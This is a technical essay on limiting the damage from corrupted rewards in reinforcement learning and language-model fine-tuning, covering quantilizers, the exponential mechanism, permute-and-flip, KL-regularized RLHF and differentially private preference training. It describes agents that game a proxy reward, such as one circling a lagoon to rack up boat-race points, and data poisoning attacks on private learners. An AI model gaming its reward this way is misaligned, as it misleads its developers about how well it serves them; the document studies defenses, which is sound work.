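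There are two states and, say, 100 actions. From either state, action 1 leads to an honest state, where the true and observed rewards are both just under 1. The other 99 lead to a corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Each of the 99 looks slightly better than action 1, so both agents spend more than 99% of their time in the corrupt state. More randomness barely helps, since an agent that ignored rewards and chose evenly among the actions would still go to the corrupt state 99% of the time. The quantilizing agent chooses between the two states instead of the 100 actions, so it picks the honest state half the time.

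The protection therefore depends on what the agent randomizes over. A quantilizer whose base policy chose uniformly among the 100 actions would also fail. Its 1/q harm bound would hold but be useless, because the base policy already does nearly as much harm as possible. Randomizing over states instead of actions is not always safe either. If the robot's state description also recorded the shower's water temperature, one corrupt state would become many.

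The same issue arises when a penalty, rather than an explicit random choice, keeps a policy close to the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost none of the penalties on changes in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward, because small changes at each step can lead to very different states. In their gridworld, a robot earned true reward for watering tomatoes, but its proxy also rewarded standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes looked watered. The base policy earned a true reward of 5.86, and optimizing the proxy without a penalty reduced it to 2.35. With each penalty at its best strength, a chi-squared penalty on changes in action probabilities gave 6.24, and one on changes in how often the robot visited each state gave 9.07.

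### The experiment

Everitt and colleagues tested their agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile is corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and every other tile gives 0.1. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays put. Walking into a wall gives 0, and the grid never resets.

The experiment compared Q-learning with ε = 0.1, softmax Q-learning, and quantilizing agents with thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The theory recommends 0.8 for one corrupt tile in 25. Each agent had 100 runs of one million steps. The table gives the average true reward, with the standard deviation across runs for the quantilizing agents. The last row gives the calculated average for an agent that picks one of the goal tiles or the corrupt tile with equal probability and stays there.

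| Agent | One goal | Two goals | Four goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 ± 0.35 | 0.594 ± 0.43 | 0.738 ± 0.35 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 ± 0.27 | 0.621 ± 0.42 | 0.666 ± 0.39 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 ± 0.18 | 0.504 ± 0.45 | 0.765 ± 0.32 |
| Even choice (calculated) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

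Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, and softmax spent most of its time there. With four goals, the quantilizing agents earned at least six times as much true reward as softmax. Q-learning's observed reward averaged 0.924 with four goals, and the quantilizing agents' averaged 0.915 to 0.926, so the observed rewards would not have revealed the difference in true reward between them.

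The variance is high because a quantilizing agent chooses one tile per run and stays there. With four goals, it should earn about 0.9 in four runs out of five and about 0 in the fifth. That gives a standard deviation of 0.36, close to the reported values. The average is 0.72, but one robot in five fails permanently. Choosing a new tile every thousand steps would even out the results, but nearly every robot would then spend some time on the corrupt tile, which would be worse if a single stay there could cause a disaster.

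The results with one goal are harder to explain. The three thresholds should make no difference, because only the goal tile and the corrupt tile pass any of them. Yet the agent earned 0.049 with the recommended threshold, as if it had settled on the goal tile in only about five runs out of 100. That is too far below the expected 0.45 to be chance.

The scarcity of good tiles doesn't explain it either. The final regret bound doesn't apply to this grid, since it would require at least five tiles worth 0.8 or more, but an agent choosing evenly between one goal tile and one corrupt tile would still earn 0.45 on average. The program probably departed from the agent's definition. With δ = 0.2 and one goal, the average observed reward was 0.838, although an agent that stayed on either tile would observe at least 0.9. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the one-goal results are weak evidence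 about quantilizing.

The grid is also a poor guide to how much reward an agent usually loses by randomizing, because all the goal tiles are equally good and the quantilizing agent gives up almost nothing by choosing among them. In a boat-racing game that Everitt and colleagues discuss, an agent circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly and scored about 20% more than a winning strategy would. They estimate that a quantilizing agent would have to give up about that much observed reward to choose from a wide range of winning routes. They warn that the loss may be much larger when corrupt states are common or good ones are rare.

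### When the agent can't stay in one place

Most tasks require an agent to keep moving, so it has to choose among policies instead of states. Picking at random among all high-scoring policies would repeat the softmax failure, since thousands of them might get their reward from the same corrupt state.

The paper's general agent avoids this by grouping policies according to where their reward comes from. It estimates how much each state contributes to each policy's observed reward, then finds separate sets of states that can each support a policy with a total reward of at least δ. It picks a state at random from all these sets and follows the policy supported by the set containing that state. The agent is therefore more likely to choose a policy that draws on many states than one that relies on a single state, which might be corrupt.

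The first step alone makes this impractical, because a grid of 25 tiles with five actions has 5^25, or about 3 × 10^17, ways to assign one action to each tile. The guarantee also weakens when the agent spends time traveling. If it circles through four states and collects a reward of 1 in two of them, δ can't exceed 0.5. The general agent is presented only as a theoretical device. Kosoy's approach in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* avoids listing every policy but needs a trusted base policy. Carey's quantilizers trained on human demonstrations also need one.

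### Finding the corrupt state instead

Randomizing is a fallback for agents that can't check their rewards. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state's reward from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q of the reports are wrong, so the majority is correct. For example, the house robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower deserves any reward.

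Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, use the rewards the agent itself observes but assume that true rewards change gradually between neighboring states. Their algorithm flags states where the reward jumps too sharply and replaces those rewards with cautious estimates based on the other states. In two small gridworlds, an ordinary agent earned a true reward of 48, while theirs earned 64, the same as an agent trained on the true rewards. It needed roughly twice as many episodes to learn. Unlike the quantilizing agent, it ultimately sacrificed no reward, and its outcome did not depend on chance. But the method depends on true rewards being smooth, and in Everitt and colleagues' grid, a goal tile with a reward of 0.9 among tiles with rewards of 0.1 stands out almost as sharply as the corrupt one.

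## The exponential mechanism: private selection and bounded influence

When a learned reward combines many people's ratings, a designer can use tools from privacy research to limit how much any one person affects the system's choice. If changing one person's record barely changes an algorithm's output, the output reveals little about that person. The same property limits the influence of a careless or malicious rater.

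### Differential privacy

An algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's entry and any set S of outputs,

P(output in S, given D′) ≤ e^ε · P(output in S, given D) + δ

With δ = 0, changing one entry can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.105 when ε = 0.1 and about 2.72 when ε = 1.

A survey technique from the social sciences shows how randomness achieves this. Each respondent secretly flips a coin before answering a question about tax evasion. They answer truthfully if it lands tails. Otherwise, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. An evader says "yes" three quarters of the time and an honest taxpayer one quarter of the time. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A single "yes" is weak evidence of evasion, but researchers can still estimate how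 common evasion is, because the share of "yes" answers is 1/4 plus half the true share of evaders.

Always choosing the top-scoring option can't be private in this sense. Ted's blog post *Choosing things privately with the exponential mechanism* gives the example of a poll in which one book has 50 votes and two others have 49. The leader is certain to win, but if one more person votes for a runner-up, the two books tie and the runner-up's chance of winning rises from zero to a half. No finite ε allows this change, because multiplying zero by any factor still gives zero.

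### How the mechanism chooses

Adding noise is a common way to make a statistic private, but adding noise to a choice can ruin it. *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max* (Smith, 2023) gives the example of a musician setting the price of a song. If every customer would pay up to $0.70, a price of $0.69 earns nearly as much as $0.70, but no one buys at $0.71.

In 2007, McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, introduced the exponential mechanism, which adds randomness to the selection instead. It picks option a with probability

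P(a) = exp(ε · s(a)/(2Δ)) / Σ exp(ε · s(b)/(2Δ))

where s(a) is the option's score, the sum runs over all options b, and the sensitivity Δ is the most that one person's entry can change any score. A price of $0.71 earns nothing, so it gets a low probability even though it is close to the best price.

Replacing one person's entry changes each option's score by at most Δ, so it changes the numerator of that option's selection probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The denominator is a sum of such terms, so it also changes by at most this factor. In the worst case, the numerator rises and the denominator falls, and the probability grows by a factor of e^(ε/2) · e^(ε/2) = e^ε. The same limit applies to any set of options because it applies to each option in the set. The mechanism is therefore ε-differentially private, with δ = 0.

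The formula includes the 2 because some scores may rise while others fall. As Ted explains, a designer can drop it when the only possible change is adding or removing a person whose votes move every score in the same direction. Protecting against a rater who changes their ratings still requires it. In the book poll with ε = ln 2 and without the 2, each vote a book trails by halves its probability relative to the leader's, so a book three votes behind is one eighth as likely to win as the leader.

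### What privacy costs in reward

Let |A| be the number of options, and let the shortfall be the best score minus the chosen option's score. Smith proves that for any t > 0,

P(shortfall > (2Δ/ε) · (ln|A| + t)) ≤ e^−t

An option that falls short by more than this amount has less than e^−t/|A| times the best option's weight. There are fewer than |A| such options, so their combined weight, and therefore their combined probability, is less than e^−t times the best option's.

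Suppose 100 raters each score 1,000 options between 0 and 1, and the learned reward is the average, so Δ = 0.01. With ε = 1 and t = 3, the shortfall is at most

0.02 · (6.9 + 3.0) ≈ 0.2

with a probability of at least 95%.

The shortfall is often much smaller. If the 1,000 averages are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the expected shortfall is about 0.02. *Permute-and-Flip* (McKenna and Sheldon, 2020) shows that the worst case is one best option and many rivals tied for second. Each rival is much less likely to be chosen than the best option, but together they get most of the probability. With 1,000 options, the paper's formula for this case gives an expected shortfall of up to 0.088, which occurs when the best option leads by about 0.11.

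Other private rules can't avoid this kind of shortfall. If all 1,000 options start at 0.5, any ε-private rule that uses only the average scores must give at least one option a probability of 1/1,000 or less. Six raters can change their ratings so that this option rises to 0.56 and all the others fall to 0.44. With ε = 1, each rater's change multiplies the option's probability by at most e, so six changes raise it to at most 0.001 · e^6, or about 40%. The rule therefore picks an option 0.12 worse than the best at least 59% of the time, for an expected shortfall of at least 0.07.

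The same argument gives a minimum loss of roughly (Δ/ε) · ln(|A|/2) for any number of options |A|. Some private rule might therefore improve on the exponential mechanism by a constant factor, but none can remove the logarithmic dependence on the number of options. Allowing a small positive δ doesn't remove it in general either.

For most lists, ln|A| is small, and going from 1,000 options to a million only doubles it. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments) has 50,000^100 possible responses of 100 tokens. The logarithm of that number is about 1,080, and the bound with 100 raters becomes 22 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. For long responses, the mechanism has to start from something narrower than the set of all possible strings, such as a base policy, as KL-regularized training does.

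### Permute-and-flip

McKenna and Sheldon proposed a rule that keeps the same ε and never has a larger expected shortfall than the exponential mechanism. It puts the options in random order and goes through them one at a time. For each option it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with probability

exp(ε · (s(a) − best score)/(2Δ))

and it returns the first option whose coin lands heads. The best option's coin always does, so the procedure always ends.

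The exponential mechanism is equivalent to permute-and-flip with rejected options returned to the pool instead of discarded. Rejected options tend to be poor, so discarding them makes the best option more likely to be chosen. With two options whose scores differ by 6Δ/ε, the exponential mechanism picks the worse one 4.7% of the time, and permute-and-flip picks it 2.5% of the time. *The Permute-and-Flip Mechanism is Identical to Report-Noisy-Max with Exponential Noise*, by Ding, Kifer and colleagues (2021), describes permute-and-flip more simply as adding independent, exponentially distributed noise to each score and picking the highest total.

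Permute-and-flip improves on the exponential mechanism by at most a factor of two in every case McKenna and Sheldon examined. The improvement nearly vanishes in the worst case with many options, since a rule that draws from 1,000 options seldom draws the same poor one twice. With 100 raters and 1,000 options, the worst expected shortfall falls only from 0.088 to 0.085. The gain was larger on real data. One test was to find the fullest of 1,024 bins in a dataset. At ε = 0.04, permute-and-flip chose a bin averaging 5.4 items short of the fullest, and the exponential mechanism's shortfall was 1.84 times as large. To match permute-and-flip, the exponential mechanism would have needed an ε about 1.27 times larger.

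Any further gain is probably small. McKenna and Sheldon proved that, for score lists on a regular grid, any rule with a smaller expected shortfall on one list has a larger expected shortfall on another. The result covers rules that treat all options alike, ignore a constant added to every score, and never make an option less likely because its score rose relative to the others.

In *Permute-and-Flip*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2024) used the rule to generate text. A language model scores every possible next token, and the usual method samples a token using the exponential mechanism's formula, with a temperature T in place of 2Δ/ε. If an error changes each score by at most d, the probability of any token changes by a factor of at most e^(2d/T) under either method. At the same temperature, permute-and-flip chooses the highest-scoring token more often. In text completion with the 7-billion-parameter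 Llama 2 model, it lowered perplexity from 12.47 to 8.94. Lower perplexity means that a model assigns the text a higher probability.

Lower perplexity isn't always better. Always taking the top token gave a perplexity of 1.14 but very repetitive text. A measure of similarity to human writing, on which 1 is best, fell from 0.98 with ordinary sampling to 0.90 with permute-and-flip. In a question-answering test, the same measure rose from 0.86 to 0.98. The guarantee also covers only one token at a time. Over a response of 100 tokens, the same small error at every step could change the response's probability by a factor of up to e^(200d/T).

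### From sensitivity to harm

Differential privacy limits how probabilities change, and a limit on harm follows directly. Let h be the harm of the chosen action, and let H be the greatest harm possible. Expected harm can be written as a sum over thresholds:

E[h] = ∫ P(h > u) du, for u from 0 to H

For each threshold u, the actions with harm above u are a set of outputs, so changing one input raises their combined probability to at most e^ε · P(h > u) + δ. Adding up over all thresholds gives

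E′[h] ≤ e^ε · E[h] + δ · H

where E[h] is the expected harm before the change and E′[h] the expected harm after it. If the system's expected harm with honest ratings is 0.001, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0 one corrupt rater can raise it to at most 0.0027. Nobody needs to know which actions are harmful for this bound to hold, and the same is true of the quantilizer's 1/q bound. The difference is in the starting point. The quantilizer's bound multiplies the base policy's harm, and this one multiplies the harm that the system itself would do with uncorrupted inputs.

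That harm may already be high. In the example that Everitt and colleagues used against softmax, 99 of 100 actions lead to a corrupt state. Suppose a reward error raises the score of all 99 from 0 to 1, and the agent uses the exponential mechanism with Δ = 1 and ε = 1. The agent enters the corrupt state 98% of the time with correct scores and 99% of the time with the error. The error has little influence, as the theorem requires, but the agent nearly always enters the corrupt state even without it.

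The δ term matters most when the worst harm is very large. An algorithm that obeys one particular rater with probability δ and otherwise ignores everyone is (0, δ)-differentially private. If that rater is malicious, the algorithm adds up to δ · H to the expected harm, which is the most the bound allows. If δ is one in a million and a possible disaster is a million times worse than an ordinary accident, the expected harm can rise by the equivalent of one ordinary accident per choice. The exponential mechanism and permute-and-flip both have δ = 0, so they avoid this problem.

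### Several corrupted inputs

If k inputs change, we can change them one at a time. With δ = 0, each step multiplies expected harm by at most e^ε, so

E′[h] ≤ e^(kε) · E[h]

If δ is positive, each step adds δ · H and multiplies the extra term from earlier steps by e^ε, so the total extra term after k steps is δ · H · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)).

The factor grows quickly. At ε = 1 it is 148 for five corrupt raters and 22,000 for ten. A smaller ε slows the growth but costs reward. To keep the factor at e for k corrupt raters, a designer has to set ε = 1/k. With n raters scoring between 0 and 1, Δ is 1/n, and the bound on the shortfall becomes

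(2k/n) · (ln|A| + t)

so the price depends on the fraction of raters who are corrupt. With 1,000 options and 95% confidence, protection against 1% of raters costs up to 0.2 in reward. Protection against 5% costs up to 0.99, almost the entire scale. Hiring more raters helps only if the corrupt ones become a smaller share of the total. This makes the method a poor defense against mistakes that raters have in common. If 30 out of 100 overlook the same flaw in an answer, the harm bound at ε = 1 contains a factor of e^30 and is useless.

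An attacker who deliberately corrupts training data is said to poison it. The inequality implies that multiplying expected harm by a factor of F requires changing at least ln(F)/ε inputs, which is 47 inputs for a hundredfold increase at ε = 0.1. This minimum holds for any type of attack. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) studied differential privacy as a defense against poisoning in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*. They showed that private learners resist an attacker who can poison only a few items, then designed attacks on two standard types of private learner. One type adds noise to the trained model, and the other adds a random term to the function that training minimizes. Their attacks succeeded once they could poison enough examples, as the theory predicts.

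### What a rater can gain by lying

Bidders in an auction may misstate what they would pay in order to get a lower price. McSherry and Talwar showed that differential privacy limits how much they can gain by lying. The argument uses the harm inequality, with the bidder's own benefit in place of harm. If the outcome is worth between 0 and 1 to a bidder, lying can multiply its expected value by at most e^ε, so the expected gain is at most e^ε − 1. At ε = 0.1, this is about 0.105. If k bidders coordinate their lies, each can gain at most e^(kε) − 1 in expectation.

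Like a dishonest bidder, a rater who wants a language model to favor a particular company's products can expect to achieve little alone under a private rule. Honest raters also have little influence, so a rater who cares only about the model's final behavior loses almost nothing by clicking at random. Private selection therefore discourages manipulation without encouraging careful work, and raters need another incentive to be careful, such as payment for accuracy.

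### The 1,000 actions with the exponential mechanism

In the example with 1,000 actions, the error replaces the harmful action's score. If scores must lie between 0 and 1, a single error can move a score from 0 to 1, so Δ = 1. With ε = 1, the mechanism then weights each action by e^(s/2), so an action that scores 1 is only about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.

With a corrupted score of 1, the harmful action gets a probability of about 0.0013, compared with 0.0008 if its score were correct. But the mean true reward is 0.54, barely above the base policy's 0.50. The table gives exact results for this and larger values of ε. The last column shows what happens if the score is corrupted to 2 and the designer has not enforced the upper limit of 1.

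| ε (with Δ = 1) | Probability of the harmful action, score 1 | Mean true reward, score 1 | Mean true reward, correct scores | Probability of the harmful action, score 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.0021 |
| 10 | 0.0050 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.010 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.996 |
| 50 | 0.025 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The rows with good rewards have useless privacy guarantees. At ε = 20, one changed score may in principle multiply expected harm by e^20, or about 485 million. Yet the harmful action's actual probability is only 1%, because about 100 harmless actions have scores within 0.1 of its corrupted score and together receive most of the probability. This protection depends on the particular scores in the example. If the harmful action's corrupted score were 2, no harmless action would have a similar score, and its probability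 would rise from 1% to more than 99%.

A quantilizer, which uses only the ranking, avoids this jump and also gets more true reward at the same level of risk. With q = 0.1, it picks the harmful action 1% of the time and has a mean true reward of 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the exponential mechanism at ε = 20. The exponential mechanism loses reward because it sometimes picks mediocre actions that a quantilizer excludes.

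The exponential mechanism does much better if the corruption is one bad rater among 100. Then Δ = 0.01, and ε = 1 gives the same weights as ε = 100 in the table. Mean true reward is 0.98, so the mechanism loses about 2% of the available reward, compared with almost half at the same ε when an error can replace a whole score. One rater can raise the harmful action's score only from 0 to 0.01, which leaves its probability below one in 10^22. Even if 90 of the 100 raters gave the action full marks, its probability would be only about 1 in 3,000.

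### How stable is a quantilizer?

For a quantilizer, no finite ε applies if one action's score can change by any amount, because that action may cross the cutoff and go from zero probability to positive probability.

The total amount of probability that moves is nevertheless limited. Suppose a's score rises. The other actions keep their order relative to one another, so the only effect is that a moves ahead of some of them. Those actions may lose probability, and none can gain any. All the probability that moves therefore goes to a, which can never have more than π0(a)/q. If a's score falls, the same argument works in reverse. For a change to a's score, the quantilizer satisfies the definition of differential privacy with

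ε = 0 and δ = π0(a)/q

however large the change. The increase in expected harm is at most h(a) · π0(a)/q, since only a gains probability when its score rises. When its score falls, the probability it loses goes to other actions, and the limit is H · π0(a)/q. For the harmful action in the example and q = 0.01, both limits are 0.1.

A δ of 0.1 would be unacceptable for protecting privacy, because it could mean exposing somebody's record one time in ten. As a limit on harm it may be tolerable, depending on how bad the worst action is. δ also grows slowly as more scores are corrupted. Corrupting the scores of ten actions, each with a base probability of 0.001, moves at most 10% of the probability in a quantilizer with q = 0.1. For ten changed scores at ε = 1, the exponential mechanism's bound allows an action's probability to change by a factor of up to 22,000.

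The quantilizer has no such stability when one rater affects every score. With q = 0.01, it chooses among the ten actions scored 0.990 to 0.999. The next ten score 0.980 to 0.989. If one of 100 raters had given the first ten full marks and the next ten zero, reversing those ratings would lower the first group's scores by 0.01 and raise the second group's by 0.01, swapping their ranks. All of the quantilizer's probability would then move to the second group. The learned reward would hardly change, but if the second group were harmful and the first were not, expected harm could rise from zero to the maximum that the 1/q bound allows.

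## KL-regularized fine-tuning as an exponential mechanism

The exponential mechanism starts from a uniform distribution over all options, so it can't handle long responses from a language model. Developers usually fine-tune language models with a KL penalty instead. The optimal policy under that penalty follows the same formula but starts from the base policy.

### Deriving the policy

The designer looks for the policy π that maximizes

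J(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − η · KL(π‖π0)

The first term is the expected learned reward, and the second is a charge for moving away from the base policy. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π0(a) · exp(r(a)/η) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(b) · exp(r(b)/η)

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(a) = η · ln(π*(a)/π0(a)) + η · ln Z

If we substitute this for r(a) in the objective, the base policy cancels out:

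J(π) = η · ln Z − η · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π* is the only optimal policy.

Suppose the base policy is equally likely to give two responses, with learned rewards of 0.8 and 0.6. At η = 0.1, the fine-tuned policy is e^2, or about 7.4, times as likely to give the higher-reward response as the other, so it gives that response 88% of the time. At η = 1, it does so only 55% of the time. If the base policy gave the lower-reward response 100 times as often as the other, the fine-tuned policy would give the higher-reward response only 7% of the time, even at η = 0.1.

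When the base policy is uniform, π* is the exponential mechanism with 1/η in place of ε/(2Δ), so ε = 2Δ/η. Zhang and colleagues prove that the same ε holds for any base policy. π0(a) does not depend on the data, so it cancels in the ratio of an action's probabilities before and after the data change, and the rest of the usual proof still applies. If one rater can move any score by at most 0.01 and η = 0.1, then ε = 0.2, and that rater can multiply a response's probability by at most 1.22. The developer does not need to add noise to get this guarantee, because sampling from the policy is already random.

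### Actions with separate ratings

The simplest application is a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a fixed list of actions and no context. Each data point is a rating of one action, between 0 and R. Zhang and colleagues score an action by its average rating minus a penalty of β0/√N(a), where N(a) is its number of ratings and β0 scales the penalty. The penalty is largest for actions with few ratings, because their averages are the least reliable.

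If every action has at least N ratings, with N above 1, then adding or removing one rating changes any score by at most 2R/(N − 1) + β0/(2(N − 1)^(3/2)). Multiplying by 2/η gives

ε = (1/η) · (4R/(N − 1) + β0/(N − 1)^(3/2))

With R = 1, β0 = 1 and η = 0.1, ε is 0.41 if every action has at least 101 ratings, but 50 if some action has only two. Replacing a rating amounts to removing one and adding another, which doubles ε.

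Zhang and colleagues show that the policy is still private when the scores of a few poorly tested actions can change by any amount, as long as the combined probability of those actions never exceeds δ0. In that case, Δ covers only the other actions, and δ = δ0 · e^(2Δ/η). The limit on probability must hold both before and after the change. The penalty helps by making poorly tested actions less likely, which also makes the policy less likely to choose an action that looks good only because it has little data. Suppose one action has a single rating of 1 and another has 100 ratings that average 0.5. With β0 = 1, their scores after the penalty are 0 and 0.4. If the base policy gives them equal probability and η = 0.1, the fine-tuned policy picks the well-tested action about 55 times as often.

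### Flipping one preference label

Preference data for language models usually consist of comparisons between two responses. Label privacy protects only the rater's choice and treats the prompt and the responses as public. It limits how much the output probabilities can change when one rater's choice flips.

For this case, Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is linear. Each prompt-response pair has a vector of d features, such as the values in a language model's last layer, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. The feature vector has Euclidean norm at most 1 and the weight vector has norm at most B, so two responses' rewards can differ by at most 2B. The developer chooses the weights that make the raters' choices most likely under the standard preference model.

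The compared responses also have to differ in every direction of the feature space. In each direction, their squared differences must add up to at least n/(k1 · d), where n is the number of comparisons and k1 is a constant that is smaller when coverage is better. A response sampled from the KL-regularized policy then has label privacy with

ε = (2 + 2e^(2B)) · k1 · d/(nη)

In the proof, each comparison contributes one term to the gradient of the training loss, and these terms sum to zero at the fitted weights. Flipping one label changes one term by a limited amount, and the weights shift until the sum is zero again. They shift less when there are many comparisons in every direction, because even a small shift then changes the gradient substantially. Since the feature vector has length at most 1, no response's reward changes by more than the weights do. The general result for KL-regularized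 policies converts this change in reward into ε.

The exponential in B comes from the flat ends of the preference curve. The predicted chance that raters choose the better response is 88% at a reward difference of 2 and 99.995% at a difference of 10. At the flat ends, changing the weights hardly changes the predictions, so the weights may have to change a lot to balance one surprising label.

With k1 = 1, d = 100, n = 100,000 and η = 0.1, ε is about 0.17 if B = 1, so one flipped label can multiply a response's probability by at most 1.18. If B = 5, ε is about 440, which is too large to give a useful limit, and reducing it to 1 would take about 44 million comparisons. The proof in the paper's appendix appears to leave out a factor of 2, so the correct values may be closer to 0.34 and 880, but this difference is far smaller than the effect of B.

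Numerical ratings avoid this problem. With ratings between 0 and 1, a linear reward, and the same d, n, k1 and η, the corresponding bound is about 2 for any B. Ordinary least-squares fitting has no flat region, so one odd rating can't move the weights as far.

### Conditions on the guarantee

Developers usually train the whole network, so most reward models are not linear in a fixed list of features. Even a linear model may use thousands of features. With 2,000 features instead of 100, ε at B = 1 would be about 3.4, assuming equally good coverage.

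Coverage depends only on the prompts and responses in the particular dataset, so a developer can measure it before anyone labels the data. But if the compared responses never differ in some direction, the theorem gives no finite ε. The reward model is also most likely to be wrong in that direction, because no rater has compared responses that differ in it.

The guarantee also assumes that the developer finds the best policy exactly. This is rarely possible for a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response. If the trained policy's probability for each response is within a factor of e^c of the best policy's, ε rises by 2c. Over a 100-token response, a 5% error in the probability of each token can add up to c = 4.9, which raises ε by almost 10.

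The guarantee covers only one sampled response. Drawing T responses from the same policy raises the limit to Tε, so at ε = 0.17 a hundred responses have a combined ε of about 17. A tighter bound lowers this to about 12 if the developer accepts an additional δ of one in a million. Neither figure offers meaningful privacy, and a model that answers millions of users gives far more than a hundred responses.

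Zhang and colleagues wrote about privacy and mention reward hacking only as a common reason for using a KL penalty. The inference that their theorem also protects against reward errors relies on the earlier inequality, which limits harm when sensitivity is limited. At ε = 0.17, one flipped label can raise expected harm by at most 18%, and ten can multiply it by at most about 5.4.

Repeated sampling matters less for harm than for privacy. As with repeated quantilizing, the weaker limit matters only when responses cause harm in combination, as when several code changes together open a security hole. If the total harm is just the sum of the harms from each response, the 18% limit applies to the total.

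### The 1,000 actions with a KL penalty

Because the base policy in the 1,000-action example is uniform, the KL-regularized policy at η = 0.1 has the same probabilities as the exponential mechanism at ε = 20. As before, it chooses the harmful action about 1% of the time if that action's corrupted score is 1, and 99.6% of the time if the score is 2. The mean true reward is 0.89 when the score is 1.

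The 1% doesn't follow from the privacy guarantee, because ε = 20 lets the action's probability grow by a factor of up to 485 million. With the correct score of 0, the policy would pick the harmful action about once in 2.2 million choices. Multiplying that probability by 485 million gives an upper limit of about 221, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1.

The protection comes from the small base probability. Z is the base policy's average of exp(r/η), and an average of exponentials is never less than the exponential of the average. It follows that

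π*(a)/π0(a) ≤ exp((r(a) − m)/η)

where m is the average learned reward under the base policy. Here m is about 0.5, so a corrupted score of 1 can make the harmful action at most e^5, or 148, times as likely as before. This limits its probability to about 15%. The actual increase is only tenfold, because the many harmless actions with high scores make Z larger than this bound assumes.

The table shows what happens if we change the harmful action's base probability and divide the rest evenly among the 999 harmless actions.

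| Base probability of the harmful action | Probability when scored 1 | Probability when scored 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 99.6% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 18% |

For a score of 1, ε is 20 in every row, but the probability of harm ranges from one in 100,000 to more than a half, so a designer could not infer the risk from ε alone. For a score of 2, the probability of harm is 18% even when the base probability is one in a million, so the protection also depends on an upper limit on the learned reward.

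### What explicit privacy costs

A developer can avoid the Tε problem by making the training itself private. Using the resulting reward model or policy then adds nothing to ε, even over millions of responses, as long as nobody goes back to the preference data. The drawback is that private training requires adding noise.

One method is for raters to flip some of their labels at random before the developer sees them, much like the coin flips in the tax survey. Each rater reports the true preference with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite otherwise, so at ε = 1 about 27% of the labels are wrong. The developer knows this rate and can correct for it on average, but the data are worth less. In the analysis by Wu, Thareja and colleagues (2025), in *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy*, n such labels are worth about as much as

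n · ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²

accurate ones. They also prove that, for strong privacy and enough data, no method that randomizes each label can improve on how the loss depends on n and ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

Wu and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 38,821 comparisons of assistant responses. The second and third columns of the table follow from the formulas above.

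| ε | Labels reported correctly | Equivalent number of accurate labels | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 97 | 0.530 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 2,300 | 0.554 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 22,500 | 0.607 |

The base model's win rate was 0.538, so training at ε = 0.1 did not improve it, as one might expect from the equivalent of 97 labels. A model trained without privacy reached 0.704, but it used a different training algorithm, so privacy probably accounts for only part of the gap.

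Random flipping is also not a defense against malicious raters. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) treats privacy and corruption as separate conditions and analyzes them in both orders. The order matters because the developer has to correct for the flipping, which at ε = 1 means counting each reported label 2.16 times. An attacker who alters labels after the flip therefore has 2.16 times as much influence as an honest rater has on average, while one who submits a false label before the flip has no more than an honest rater.

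Much of the recent work uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO inverts the formula for π*, using η times the logarithm of a response's density ratio as its reward, and adjusts the policy until these rewards fit the raters' choices. Random flipping biases DPO because the training treats the flipped labels as correct.

*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) removes this bias by randomizing the training steps instead of the labels. For each comparison, ordinary DPO takes a step of size s, between 0 and 1, towards the preferred response. At ε = 1, the private version takes a step of s + 0.58 with probability 73% and s − 1.58 with probability 27%. A negative step moves away from the preferred response, and the average step is still s. If the rater had made the opposite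 choice, the same two steps would be possible with their probabilities swapped, so one step reveals little about the label.

The table shows how often each trained model favored the response that people preferred in comparisons outside the training data. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Ordinary DPO | Private, ε = 1 | Private, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 62.5% | 59.8% | 56.9% |
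| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 64.8% | 63.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 66.2% | 64.9% | 61.1% |

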